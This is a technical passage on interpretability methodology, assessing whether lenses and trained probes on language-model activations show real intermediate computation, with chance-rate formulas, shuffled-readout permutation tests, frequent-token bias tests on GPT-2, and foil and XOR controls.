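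Stronger edits make the problem worse. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the 192 swaps at double strength, subtracting twice as much of the original direction and adding twice as much of the new one, and successes rose from 76 to 101. In the invented example above, doubling the edit would change the amounts of "spider" and "ant" from 5 and 1 to −3 and 9. Neither resembles the original amounts, so the 25 extra successes are weaker evidence about what the model does without an edit.

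This objection explains failed edits better than successful ones. An activation that the later layers can no longer use should produce nonsense or leave the old answer in place. It's unlikely to produce China's capital, language and continent in response to three different questions. Still, an edit might produce the right answer through a computation the model doesn't normally use. Comparing the edit with others of the same size in different directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, shows whether the direction matters, but it can't rule out this possibility.

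### Edits that carry the answer with them

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. The lens direction for "spider" may overlap with the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" with that for "6". Swapping the animal directions would then partly swap the answers too, and the model could answer 6 even if it never used the animal to look up the number of legs.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping intermediate concepts worked only because that edit contained some of the edit that swaps the answers directly. If so, both edits should take effect at the same depth, so they compared the two over different ranges of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs it has.

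The timing is good evidence against the overlap as a general explanation, but a median over successful trials can't rule it out in every trial. A more direct check would be to remove the directions for "8" and "6" from the edit and see whether the answer still changes. The France-to-China test is less decisive than it looks, because the direction for China could overlap with the directions for its capital, language and continent.

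### Scoring an intervention

An intervention test still requires a choice between exact match, top-k and rank, because the changed answer has to be scored too. Gurnee and colleagues use all three. For the two-step questions and the 192 swaps, the new answer has to rank first. In another experiment, the task is to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the top five, which happened in 88% of trials. They also plotted each item's rank before and after the swap.

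Exact match is easier to defend for an output than for a readout, because a cell may need to hold both 21 and 42, but the model can output only one next token. Exact match on the output also has a built-in baseline. If the original answer ranked first before the edit, the new answer did not, so every success is a change in the top-ranked answer.

A top-five criterion lacks this protection. When the model answers 8 to the question about legs, 6 may well be among its top five answers before any edit. For the sports and other categories, the team avoided the problem by choosing only replacements from outside the model's top ten. Researchers who use a top-k criterion to judge an intervention should report how often the new answer already met it before the edit.

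Exact match can still miss real effects. In many of the failed swaps among the 192, the original answer stayed first but the new one appeared lower in the ranking. An edit that moves the new answer from rank 500 to rank 2 has clearly affected the output, though not enough to change what the model writes.

The swap was meant to change the character count from 46 to 66, but the model answered 65, which is another near miss. This answer fails under exact match but passes if any number in the sixties counts. The question about the first letter can't distinguish 65 from 66 because both start with "S". The result is good evidence that the lens coordinates influence the reported count, but weaker evidence that they hold its exact value.

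## How often top-k matches arise by chance

A lens returns a ranked list for every cell, so a researcher who checks enough cells will eventually find 21 near the top of a list, even if the model never computed it. A top-k match is therefore weak evidence until the researcher knows how often the same search would succeed by chance.

### The chance rate for one cell and for many

Suppose that the lists have nothing to do with the target and that all $N$ candidates are equally likely to take any place in them. The target is then in the top $k$ at a given cell with probability $k/N$, and it misses with probability $1 - k/N$. If the lists at $M$ cells are independent, it misses at all of them with probability $(1 - k/N)^M$. The chance of at least one match is therefore

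$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{M}.$$

A search over ten tokens and 25 layers checks 250 ranked lists. If each list ranks 100 candidate numbers at random, the chance that the target ranks first in at least one list is $1 - 0.99^{250}$, or about 92%. A lens that found the target this way in nine prompts out of ten would do no better than chance. If each list instead ranks a full vocabulary of 129,000 tokens and the target only has to reach the top ten, the chance of a match is about 2%.

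| Criterion | 1 cell | 25 cells | 250 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 among 100 numbers | 1% | 22% | 92% |
| Top-2 among 100 numbers | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Top-10 among 129,000 tokens | 0.008% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Top-100 among 129,000 tokens | 0.08% | 2% | 18% |

The product $Mk/N$ is the average number of cells that match by chance. When it is small, it is also roughly the chance of at least one match. To keep that chance below 5%, a top-1 search among 100 numbers can cover at most five cells, and a search of 250 cells over the full vocabulary can use a $k$ of at most 26.

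Restricting the candidates to numbers therefore produces more chance matches as the number of cells grows. Leaving out unpromising cells helps only a little. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens's readouts as noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Dropping the first eight of the 25 layers reduces the search from 250 cells to 170, but the chance of a top-1 match among 100 numbers is still 82%.

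Brauer and colleagues pool the results by ranking each token by its total score over all the cells. This works better because it gives only one list per prompt, so a given number has a 2% chance of making the top two of 100, however many cells contribute to the totals.

### Why the formula is unreliable

Real cells aren't independent, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers therefore tend to produce similar lists. Suppose the 250 cells form 25 groups of ten with identical lists. The search then has 25 separate chances, and the chance of finding a top-1 match among 100 numbers falls from 92% to 22%. The average number of matching cells per prompt is 2.5 in both cases, but identical lists concentrate the matches in fewer prompts.

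Counting the candidates that appear avoids this problem. If every candidate is equally likely to be the target, the chance of a match is $D/N$, where $D$ is the average number of different candidates that appear in the top $k$ of at least one searched cell. If the lists were independent, about 92 of the 100 numbers would rank first in at least one of 250 cells. If only 12 do, the chance of a match is 12%.

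Targets are rarely so evenly distributed, though. When a prompt adds two random digits from 0 to 9, the sum is 9 ten times as often as it is 18. Let $p_v$ be the share of prompts whose target is $v$, and let $a_v$ be the share of prompts in which $v$ appears in the top $k$ of a searched cell. For readouts unrelated to the targets, the chance of a match is

$$P = \sum_{v \in C} p_v\, a_v.$$

A lens that ranks 10 first in every cell of every prompt, regardless of the model's activations, succeeds on 20% of the prompts if 10 is the target in 20% of them, and on none if 10 is never the target. For 250 cells, the simple formula gives 92% in both cases.

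The 2% for the full vocabulary is even less reliable, because a lens may favour all numbers once the model has detected a sum. Brauer and colleagues ranked integers only against one another because the Jacobian lens they fitted to DeepSeek V3 raised all the number tokens together through about the first two-thirds of the model. If the top ten at every cell were random numbers from 0 to 999, only 1,000 of the 129,000 tokens could appear there. The chance of a match would then be 10/1,000, or 1%, at one cell, and the chance of at least one match over 250 independent cells would be 92% instead of 2%.

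A researcher can't tell from $k$, $N$ and $M$ alone which of these situations applies, so they have to measure the chance rate from the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues' no-instruction baseline and Ni and Zou's control entities both provide this measurement. Shuffling the targets is more general because it doesn't require extra prompts or choosing a control word.

### The shuffled-readout control

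Unlike a shuffled-label control, this procedure involves no retraining, because it keeps every readout and changes only which target it has to match.

1. Apply the lens to all $n$ prompts and store the ranked lists from every cell in the search.
2. Score the real pairing, for example by the number of prompts whose target reaches the top $k$ in any searched cell.
3. Reassign the targets among the prompts so that none stays in place.
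4. Repeat the search with the same cells, candidates and $k$, and record the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $m$ shuffled scores, and let $b$ be the number that equal or exceed the real score.
6. Compute

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The average shuffled score is the measured chance rate, and $p$ indicates how surprising the real score would be if the readouts were unrelated to their targets. The real pairing would then be another random pairing, so, ignoring ties, its score would be equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places when all the scores are ranked. The probability that at most $b$ shuffled scores exceed it is therefore $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

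Many researchers report $b/m$ instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false positives too common. At a significance threshold $\alpha$, the false-positive rate becomes

$$\frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m+1},$$

where $\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor$ is $m\alpha$ rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, it is 2/21, or 9.5%.

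The problem gets worse with many tests, because $b/m$ can be zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, which uses 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. Similarly, a researcher who tested 576 cells separately with 99 shuffles each would expect about six zeros by chance. Repeating the whole search inside every shuffle avoids this because it produces one test for all the cells together.

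The number of shuffles also limits how small $p$ can be. The smallest possible value is 0.5 with one shuffle and 0.001 with 999. Brauer and colleagues used a single shuffle for one of their tasks, which still gives a useful baseline when the shuffled score is around 1% and the real score is many times higher.

### A worked example with four prompts

In this invented example, a researcher searches three cells in each of four prompts and counts a success if the bracketed sum ranks first among 100 numbers in any cell.

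| Prompt starts with | Target | Top number in each cell | Own target found? | Other prompts' targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( 4 + 17 ) | 21 | 10, 21, 42 | yes | 10 |
| ( 6 + 9 ) | 15 | 10, 15, 30 | yes | 10 |
| ( 5 + 7 ) | 12 | 10, 21, 24 | no | 10, 21 |
| ( 3 + 7 ) | 10 | 10, 20, 27 | yes | none |

The real score is three out of four, or 75%. By the formula, the chance rate is $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. But there are nine ways to reassign the targets so that none stays in place. Six of them give one match and three give two, for an average score of 33%. This average is higher than 3% mostly because the target 10 appears in every readout. It matches any prompt it is assigned to, so its match in the fourth prompt is no evidence that the lens detected that prompt's sum.

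The researcher can also get the same 33% by counting, since four of the twelve ways to pair a readout with another prompt's target match. The researcher needs the shuffles only for the p-value.

None of the nine shuffled scores reaches three, so the rule gives $p = 1/10$, which is too low. If targets may stay in place, there are 24 pairings, including the real one, and four of them score three. The exact p-value is therefore 4/24, or about 0.17.

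The rule fails here because it requires the allowed shuffles to form a group. Among other things, this means that doing one allowed shuffle after another must give an allowed shuffle. The shuffles allowed here each move every target, but two of them in a row can put a target back where it started. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) warns that a test based on a set that isn't a group can produce far too many false positives or far too few.

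Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give an example with four random values and three allowed rearrangements. A p-value of 1/3 should occur at most a third of the time by luck, but the uncorrected rule produces it half the time. Their remedy is to draw one extra shuffle $\sigma_0$ from the same set and combine every other shuffle with its reverse:

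$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,j : T(\sigma_j \circ \sigma_0^{-1}) \ge T_{\text{real}}\,\}}{m+1}.$$

Here $T$ is the score after a reassignment, and $j$ runs from 1 to $m$. Applying the correction to all three rearrangements in the example lowers the frequency from a half to a sixth. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) relies on the same result, which holds for any set of shuffles the researcher fixes without looking at the data.

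A simpler solution is to allow shuffles that leave some targets in place when computing the p-value, and to use only mismatched pairs for the chance rate. An unrestricted shuffle leaves one target in place on average, whatever the number of prompts. One target is a quarter of the data in the example above but only 0.2% with 500 prompts, so the two kinds of shuffle should give similar results for large test sets.

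### What the shuffle preserves and what it destroys

The shuffle doesn't change the readouts, so it preserves the number of cells in the search, the similarity between neighbouring layers and the lens's preference for certain tokens. It also preserves how often each target occurs. All of these affect the shuffled scores as much as the real one, so they can't explain a gap between the two.

Shuffling targets across prompts breaks every link between a prompt and its target, including links that don't involve the computed value. Suppose a lens lists numbers slightly above the largest number in the prompt. For "( 4 + 17 )" it might list 18 to 22, which includes the correct target, 21, but not a target of 90 taken from another prompt. The real score would then exceed the shuffled scores even if the lens had picked up only the rough size of the numbers in the prompt. Shuffling targets only among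 prompts with the same largest number would remove this advantage, just as shuffling labels within a position does for trained probes.

The shuffle also can't account for choices the researcher made outside it. If the researcher tried 25 layers and reported the best one, they also need to try all 25 layers on each shuffle and keep the best score. Otherwise they are comparing the best of 25 real scores with shuffled scores that each come from a single layer.

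A lens can get a small p-value and still read the value poorly. With several thousand prompts, a score of 38% could be clearly distinguishable from a chance rate of 34%, even though the lens beats chance by only four points. A paper should therefore report the chance rate next to the score, whatever the p-value.

### Frequent tokens and a test on GPT-2

The problem with the number 10 in the worked example also applies to other common tokens. Language models give common tokens higher scores than rare ones, and a lens does the same because it uses the model's own output step. A common target can therefore rank high in cells that contain no information about it.

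A small test from 2026 shows how large the effect can be. A self-described beginner, who relied on AI help for all the code, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The main score was the median rank that each lens gave to the model's top next-token prediction over 60 held-out prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and at the remaining layer it did better by one rank.

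This result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison of next-token predictions. The GPT-2 test didn't score intermediate steps, so it isn't evidence about them. The beginner also checked tokens up to five places ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have had a better chance, and the Jacobian lens lost there too, but a later token in the text isn't an intermediate value. GPT-2 is also a favourable case for the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues had noted.

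Programming errors probably don't explain the losses. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and the derivatives agreed with direct measurements on the network. The first fit used only 30 text sequences, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts, but refitting on 150 sequences changed little.

The more useful finding concerns the ranks themselves. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. If the relationship is linear, frequency accounts for about 43% of the variation in the bias. Removing the bias made both lenses look much worse at the earliest layer:

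| Lens | Rank with the bias | Rank without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000. Without the bias, the Jacobian lens did worse than that, so its rank of 2,759 came entirely from the preference for common tokens. It still did worse than the other lens at all 11 layers. A bias that both lenses share can therefore greatly distort each lens's rank without changing which lens does better.

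It can also reverse the order. In another experiment, the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ and set the rest to zero. The Jacobian lens then had the higher score at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, and the top five contained only commas, spaces and similar filler. Most of the remaining entries belonged to two residual stream dimensions known to take extremely large values in GPT-2. The lens was producing nearly the same list of common tokens for every prompt, which scores well when the model's next token is often a common one.

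A shuffled-readout control would have shown that this win was spurious. If a lens returns the same list for every prompt, reassigning the targets only changes which prompt gets which rank, so the median rank stays the same, every shuffled score ties with the real one, and $p$ is 1. The nine-token lens wasn't perfectly constant, but its score could hardly have beaten the shuffled scores by much.

### Subtracting the mean and reading the list

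The usual way to remove such tokens is to subtract what all the readouts have in common. For each layer and position $c$, Brauer and colleagues average a token's probability over all examples and subtract the average from its probability in example $i$:

$$\tilde{P}_{i,c}(v) = P_{i,c}(v) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{j,c}(v).$$

Suppose at one cell the token "10" has a probability of 0.30 in each of 100 prompts, while "21" has 0.15 in one prompt and zero in the others. After the subtraction, "10" has a score of 0 everywhere, and "21" has 0.1485 in its own prompt, where it moves from second place to first. The subtraction corrects for the output bias, and it also removes tokens that are common only at a certain layer or that come from the format of the prompt.

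The subtraction can also remove a correct value. In the worked example, 10 was noise in three prompts but the correct sum in the fourth, and the subtraction would delete it from all four. If every prompt had the same target, it would delete that target from every prompt.

Brauer and colleagues measured the effect on problems in which DeepSeek V3 had to add two atomic numbers. They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to guess both numbers. The table shows how often both numbers were among its first two or first ten guesses.

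| Filler tokens | Guessing model | Top-2, raw | Top-2, mean subtracted | Top-10, raw | Top-10, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dots | Haiku | 55.3% | 56.1% | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| Ten dots | Sonnet | 73.8% | 82.4% | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| Counting to ten | Haiku | 45.1% | 43.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% |
| Counting to ten | Sonnet | 68.1% | 78.3% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

The largest loss is Haiku's 11.5 points with counting filler. Brauer and colleagues explain that counting makes digit tokens common in every example, so the subtraction suppresses them even when they are part of the answer. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Sonnet improved on the same lists. Sonnet may have made better use of the other tokens, such as the names of elements. Whether the subtraction helps therefore depends partly on who or what reads the list.

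Subtracting only the output bias is a milder correction with a similar drawback. Small and round numbers are common in text, so removing the bias tends to lower their rank even when one of them is the correct sum. If the target is the model's next token, as in the GPT-2 test, the bias is also a legitimate part of the prediction.

Reading the top tokens is the easiest check, and it was enough to expose the nine-token lens. But a reader may mistake meaningful tokens for noise and discard them. One list that Brauer and colleagues print, from a problem about atomic numbers, starts with the Chinese character for boron, which is element 5. "Neptune" comes second, "filler" third and "93", the atomic number of neptunium, fourth. "Filler" is an artefact of the prompt, and someone cleaning the list might well delete the Chinese character along with it. If the task's target were the element's name,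 that would remove the strongest match. A researcher who wants to exclude tokens by hand should choose the exclusions on separate prompts, then apply them to both the real and the shuffled pairings.

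## Whether the model or the probe computed the value

A trained probe can return the right sum for every pair of numbers and outperform a shuffled control even if no layer of the model has added the numbers.

All the probe needs is an activation that holds both numbers along separate directions. Suppose the model has copied the two bracketed numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the equals sign and done nothing else with them:

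$$h = a\,u + b\,v.$$

If $u$ and $v$ don't lie along the same line, there are weights $w$ for which $w \cdot u = 1$ and $w \cdot v = 1$. Then

$$w \cdot h = a\,(w \cdot u) + b\,(w \cdot v) = a + b.$$

With $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 3)$, these weights are $w = (0.4, 0.2)$:

| Prompt starts with | Activation $h$ | $w \cdot h$ |
|---|---|---|
| ( 4 + 17 ) | (25, 55) | 10 + 11 = 21 |
| ( 6 + 9 ) | (21, 33) | 8.4 + 6.6 = 15 |
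| ( 5 + 7 ) | (17, 26) | 6.8 + 5.2 = 12 |

Two training examples are enough to determine two weights, so a regression probe without an offset, trained on only the first two prompts, will predict the third prompt's value exactly.

A classification probe can do the same. If it gives each candidate sum $c$ the weights $2c\,w$ and the offset $-c^2$, the score is

$$s_c = 2c\,(w \cdot h) - c^2 = (w \cdot h)^2 - (w \cdot h - c)^2.$$

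The term $(w \cdot h)^2$ is the same for every candidate, so the whole number closest to $w \cdot h$ scores highest. For 4 + 17, the candidates 20, 21 and 22 score 440, 441 and 440. Noise doesn't change which candidate scores highest as long as it moves $w \cdot h$ by less than half a unit.

This probe also easily beats a shuffled-label control. If the two numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the most common sum comes up 10% of the time, so a probe retrained on shuffled sums can't be expected to get more than 10% of new prompts right, while the sum this probe assembles is always right.

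The numbers needn't lie along a line either. If the model had a separate direction for each possible first number and each possible second number, the probe could compute the sum by giving the direction for 4 a weight of 4, the direction for 17 a weight of 17, and so on. In all these cases the sum is linearly decodable, but that doesn't show that the model computed it.

### What each test predicts

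Several tests can help to tell whether the model or the probe computed a sum. In the table below, a foil is a value, such as $a - b$, that the task never requires.

| Test | If the probe adds the numbers | If the model wrote the sum into the activation |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of numbers | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Probe on the input numbers alone | As accurate as on the activation | May be just as accurate for a sum, but not for a remainder |
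| Same model with shuffled weights | Succeeds if both numbers still reach the cell | Fails |
| Target that isn't linear in the inputs | Fails | Succeeds if the model computed it |
| Foil | As accurate as for the sum | Less accurate, unless both numbers are readable too |
| Prompts the model gets wrong | Returns the true sum | Returns the model's wrong sum |

Testing the probe on new pairs of numbers doesn't show whether the model or the probe did the addition, because the weights in the example above work for any pair. Kudo and colleagues' held-out sums therefore don't rule out that the probe did it.

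A fair baseline that uses only the inputs is a probe trained on the joined embedding vectors of the two number tokens. A probe at the equals sign can't serve as this baseline, because before any attention the vector there is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the numbers. The fair baseline should do very well on sums, because probes can recover integers from number embeddings almost perfectly. A probe on the model's activation can then hardly beat it, so the comparison can't show that the model computed the sum.

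Sun and colleagues ran a related check on Gemma 2 2B IT. A linear probe could compute their target, the first digit of a three-digit sum, because it equals $(a + b)/100$ rounded down. They therefore trained MLP probes at layer 5 to read the six digits of the two numbers being added. Accuracy was between 88% and 100% for each digit, but probes for the sum became accurate only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded by layer 5, where the two numbers could already be read.

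This is good but not conclusive evidence. With 560 training problems, a probe can learn to read one digit more easily than it can learn to combine six. The model may also rearrange the numbers in later layers into a form that is easier for the probe to add. Training a probe for a foil in the deep layers, where the sum is readable, would test that possibility directly.

### Products, carries and remainders

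Whether a linear probe can compute a value from the inputs depends on how the model stores those inputs. If the probe can't compute the value itself, its success would seem to show that the model did.

If a linear classifier gives two activations the same label, it gives that label to every point on the straight line between them. Suppose again that $h = a\,u + b\,v$ and the target is the product $ab$. The pairs (2, 6) and (6, 2) both have product 12, and the activation for (4, 4) is halfway between theirs. A linear classifier that labels both pairs correctly must therefore also label (4, 4) as 12, although the correct product is 16.

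This protection disappears if the model stores logarithms. With $h = u \log a + v \log b$, the same weights return $\log a + \log b$, the logarithm of the product, and a classifier can identify the product from that. This is a real possibility, since Zhu and colleagues and Yuchi and colleagues both read numbers from activations on a logarithmic scale. A product also can't show whether the model or the probe did the computation if one of its factors never changes. For example, if the prompts always double the bracketed sum, the probe can assemble 42 as easily as 21.

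Carries are a poor test of whether the model computed the value, because a probe could predict them accurately even if the model had only copied the digits. Adding two digits $a$ and $b$ produces a carry when $a + b$ is at least 10, and a linear probe can check that by comparing $w \cdot h$ with 9.5. The carries that Wen and colleagues studied have the same weakness, because a probe could compute the carry potential from the digits to the right of the column and round it down.

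Remainders are much safer to probe for, because a linear probe can't compute them perfectly from two numbers that contribute separately to its scores. For example, the pairs (2, 3) and (8, 7) both have a sum ending in 5, but the pair halfway between them, (5, 5), has a sum ending in 0. The probe still fails if every digit has its own direction. Suppose we add up the scores it gives to the correct last digits across all 100 pairs of digits, and then do the same for the digits one higher. The two totals are always equal if each number contributes to the scores separately, but a perfect probe would give the correct digits a higher total.

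An imperfect probe can still do well, however. The totals from 5 to 14 include each last digit once and cover 75 of the 100 pairs of digits, so a probe that reads only the plain sum can get the last digit right 75% of the time. Researchers should compare their result with this figure instead of the 10% expected from guessing.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that linear probes on two versions of a model could read the carries, but probes for the result digit averaged only 19.4% to 22.8% at the end of the prompt and two-thirds of the way through the reasoning. Always returning the most common digit would have scored 25.2%. These results would be expected if the probes computed the carries from digits in the prompt and the model hadn't yet computed the result. They could also arise because a result digit has more possible values than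 a carry and is harder to learn. Scores below 25.2% aren't strange, since the training gave rare digits extra weight, which makes a probe less likely to return the most common one.

Wen and colleagues' probes for the correct digit are better evidence that the model had done some arithmetic. Each digit of the answer is the last digit of the column's total plus the carry. With three random digits in the column, a probe that read only the column's total, without the carry, would be right about two-thirds of the time. Their probes were right about 95% of the time.

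*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also used remainders as targets. It studied CODI, a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words, on two-step calculations that keep only the remainder after division by 50. Linear probes could readily decode the intermediate result throughout the model's hidden reasoning, and the logit lens gave the same result. The baseline was guessing, which would be right 2% of the time. A probe on the inputs alone would have been more informative.

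### Foil values

If a probe can assemble $a + b$ from an activation, it can assemble $a - b$ too. In the example with $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 3)$, the weights $(0.8, -0.6)$ turn the activation for 4 and 17 into 20 − 33 = −13. For random digits from 0 to 9, the sum and difference are also equally hard to guess, because each has 19 possible values with the same set of frequencies.

A sum that decodes much better than the difference suggests that the model has combined the numbers. If both decode perfectly, the comparison gives no evidence that the model computed the sum, but the model may still have computed it and kept the original numbers too.

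A gap can also arise from copying, which is simpler than arithmetic. An attention head that gives both numbers equal weight and copies them along the same direction produces $h = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)\,u$. A linear probe can read the sum from this activation but not the difference. The layer has added the numbers, but perhaps only as a side effect of copying them.

Jin and Rinard (2023) carried out the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each program came after five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never showed the states in between. The trained model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

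Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's activations as it wrote each program. A probe might succeed by reading the instructions so far from the activations and working out the robot's state itself. To test this, they changed what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, every instruction gets a new meaning, so that "turn right", for instance, moves the robot forward. They kept the model's activations, recalculated the robot's states under the new rules and trained new probes. A probe that works from a list of instructions should learn the new rules as easily as the old ones. Random labels, as in a control task, would have left no rules to learn.

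The scores below, for the robot's current state, are geometric means of the accuracies for the three features.

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes always score higher under the original rules, which supports Jin and Rinard's conclusion that the model represents part of the robot's state. But the gaps are small compared with the scores, and the linear probe still scores 57.3 under rules the model never learned. Most of what the probes recover could therefore come from their own training.

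Swapping left and right gives a cleaner comparison than changing all the instructions, because it mostly mirrors the original path. When all the instructions change, four of the five turn the robot, compared with two under the original rules, so its direction changes more often and may be harder to predict. For the linear probe, the gap between the original and the swapped rules also grew as the model got better at writing correct programs, which would be a strange coincidence if the gap came only from the labels.

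The gap is smaller for more powerful probes. For the robot's state two instructions earlier, the two-layer MLP scored 85.4 under the original rules and 83.1 with all instructions changed. The MLP can evidently work out much of the state under either set of rules, so a foil matters more for more powerful probes.

### The exclusive-or debate

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. XOR isn't a linear function of the two features, so a linear probe can't compute it from them alone. At best, it can compute something like "at least one is true", which matches XOR for three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time if all four are equally common.

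Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that language models often represent such XORs linearly, even without an obvious use for them. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* set out to refute him. It tested LLaMA-2-13B on statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present has no apparent use in predicting text. Yet linear probes for this XOR on layer 14 had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, and so did probes for the XORs of other arbitrary pairs of features.

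To test whether any large network mixes its inputs enough to make XORs readable, the author shuffled the entries within each of LLaMA's weight matrices. This destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same numbers. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, so both features had reached the cell, but the XOR probe no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. Random mixing therefore doesn't explain the result, and something LLaMA learned in training must contribute to it.

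A commenter was worried that some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%. The explanation given in the discussion was the small dataset of 1,500 statements and their 1,500 negations. If true statements about India happen to be over-represented in the training set, they are under-represented in the test set, and a probe that learned to associate India with truth will do worse than guessing. The low scores went away in a test with 10,000 inputs.

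The effect doesn't appear in every model. In a preliminary test on another model, a commenter's probes could tell whether a product review was positive, and whether "Alice" came before it, with over 90% accuracy, but never exceeded 75% on the XOR of the two. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, accuracy on the XOR exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

Participants proposed several explanations. One was that a model represents a feature slightly differently when another feature is present, for instance because the same attention heads carry both. If $A$ and $B$ are 1 when the features are present and 0 otherwise, the activation might be

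$$h = A\,p + B\,q + AB\,d,$$

where $d$ is the small change that occurs when both are present. The XOR equals $A + B - 2AB$. If $p$, $q$ and $d$ are independent, a probe with $w \cdot p = 1$, $w \cdot q = 1$ and $w \cdot d = -2$ returns it exactly. However small $d$ is, the probe can compensate with large weights until noise drowns it out.

The post's author leaned towards a related explanation, that probes combine many useful features, each slightly correlated with the XOR. The experiment can't rule this out, because shuffling the weights would remove those features too. Another suggestion was that models compute many combinations early in case a later layer needs them. Shah expected both accident and usefulness to play a part.

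The discussion ended without an agreed explanation, but it weakens the case for non-linear targets as a test. Reading an XOR with nearly perfect accuracy shows that the trained network mixed the two features non-linearly, but not that the model computed the XOR as a step towards anything. The same goes for arithmetic, so remainders need foils too. If $a$ and $b$ are random digits, the last digits of $a + b$ and $a + 3b$ are equally hard to guess. A probe that reads both equally well gives no reason to think that the model was adding $a$ and $b$.

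Readable XORs would also affect how probes generalise. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for $A$ only on prompts where $B$ is false. In those prompts, $A$ and the XOR are identical, so the probe may rely on both equally. If it does, the two signals cancel out when $B$ is true, because the XOR is then the opposite of $A$, and the probe does no better than guessing. Probes usually generalise better than that, perhaps partly because the XOR signal is weaker. In LLaMA, "not" and "Alice" dominated the first and third of the main directions in which activations varied, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

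### The true value and the model's own value

A model's mistakes can separate the two hypotheses better than its correct answers. Suppose the model answers 47 instead of 49 in the running example, perhaps because it used 20 as the bracketed sum. A researcher could apply a probe trained on prompts the model gets right. If the probe returns 20, it can't simply be adding 4 and 17, and the activation probably contains the model's own mistaken result. If the probe returns 21, either the probe did the addition or the model had the right sum and made a mistake later.

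Sun and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the true first digit and the digit that Gemma wrote. Gemma got half of their 800 problems wrong, so a probe that read only its output would get the true digit about half the time. A probe that only added the input numbers would match Gemma's output about half the time. In the deepest layers, the best probes exceeded 90% accuracy on both digits, so the activations contain information about both the correct digit and Gemma's mistake.

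Sun and colleagues think the probes most plausibly refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than read out a clean correct answer. In a further experiment that fits this view, they asked the model to redo 178 steps in word problems that an error detector had correctly flagged as wrong. The model corrected at most 11.8% of them.

How much such results show depends on how often the model answers correctly. If Wen and colleagues' 705 errors at the fifth digit came from all 10,000 of their problems, Qwen3-4B wrote the correct digit about 93% of the time. A probe that only read the model's output would then score about 93% on the correct digit, about two points below their probe's 94.85%. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the model holds a correct digit separately from the one it writes. The CODI probes provide no evidence on this question, because they were fitted only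 to runs with a correct final answer.

### Why a lens is harder to fool

Defenders of lenses can reply that an untrained readout cannot learn to add. In the linear assembly above, training produced a $w$ that weights both numbers equally and an offset, $-c^2$, for each candidate $c$. A lens takes its directions from the model's weights. Even if its direction for each $c$ happened to be $2c\,w$, without the offsets the score would grow with $c$ and the largest number would always rank first.

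The heatmaps by Brauer and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. If the logit lens could add the numbers itself, it should have shown the correct sum even when DeepSeek V3 got the addition wrong, but it showed only the two numbers being added.

A lens can still list the right number when the model hasn't computed it. Brauer and colleagues found that the wrong numbers their method returned were typically other quantities from the same problem or off by one. For a prompt that starts with "( 20 + 1 )", a lens might list 21 only because it is next to 20. Similarly, it might list "spider" only because the prompt mentions a web. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing prompts in which the target isn't close to any visible number, or by checking how often the lens lists "spider" for prompts that mention webs but don't require "spider".

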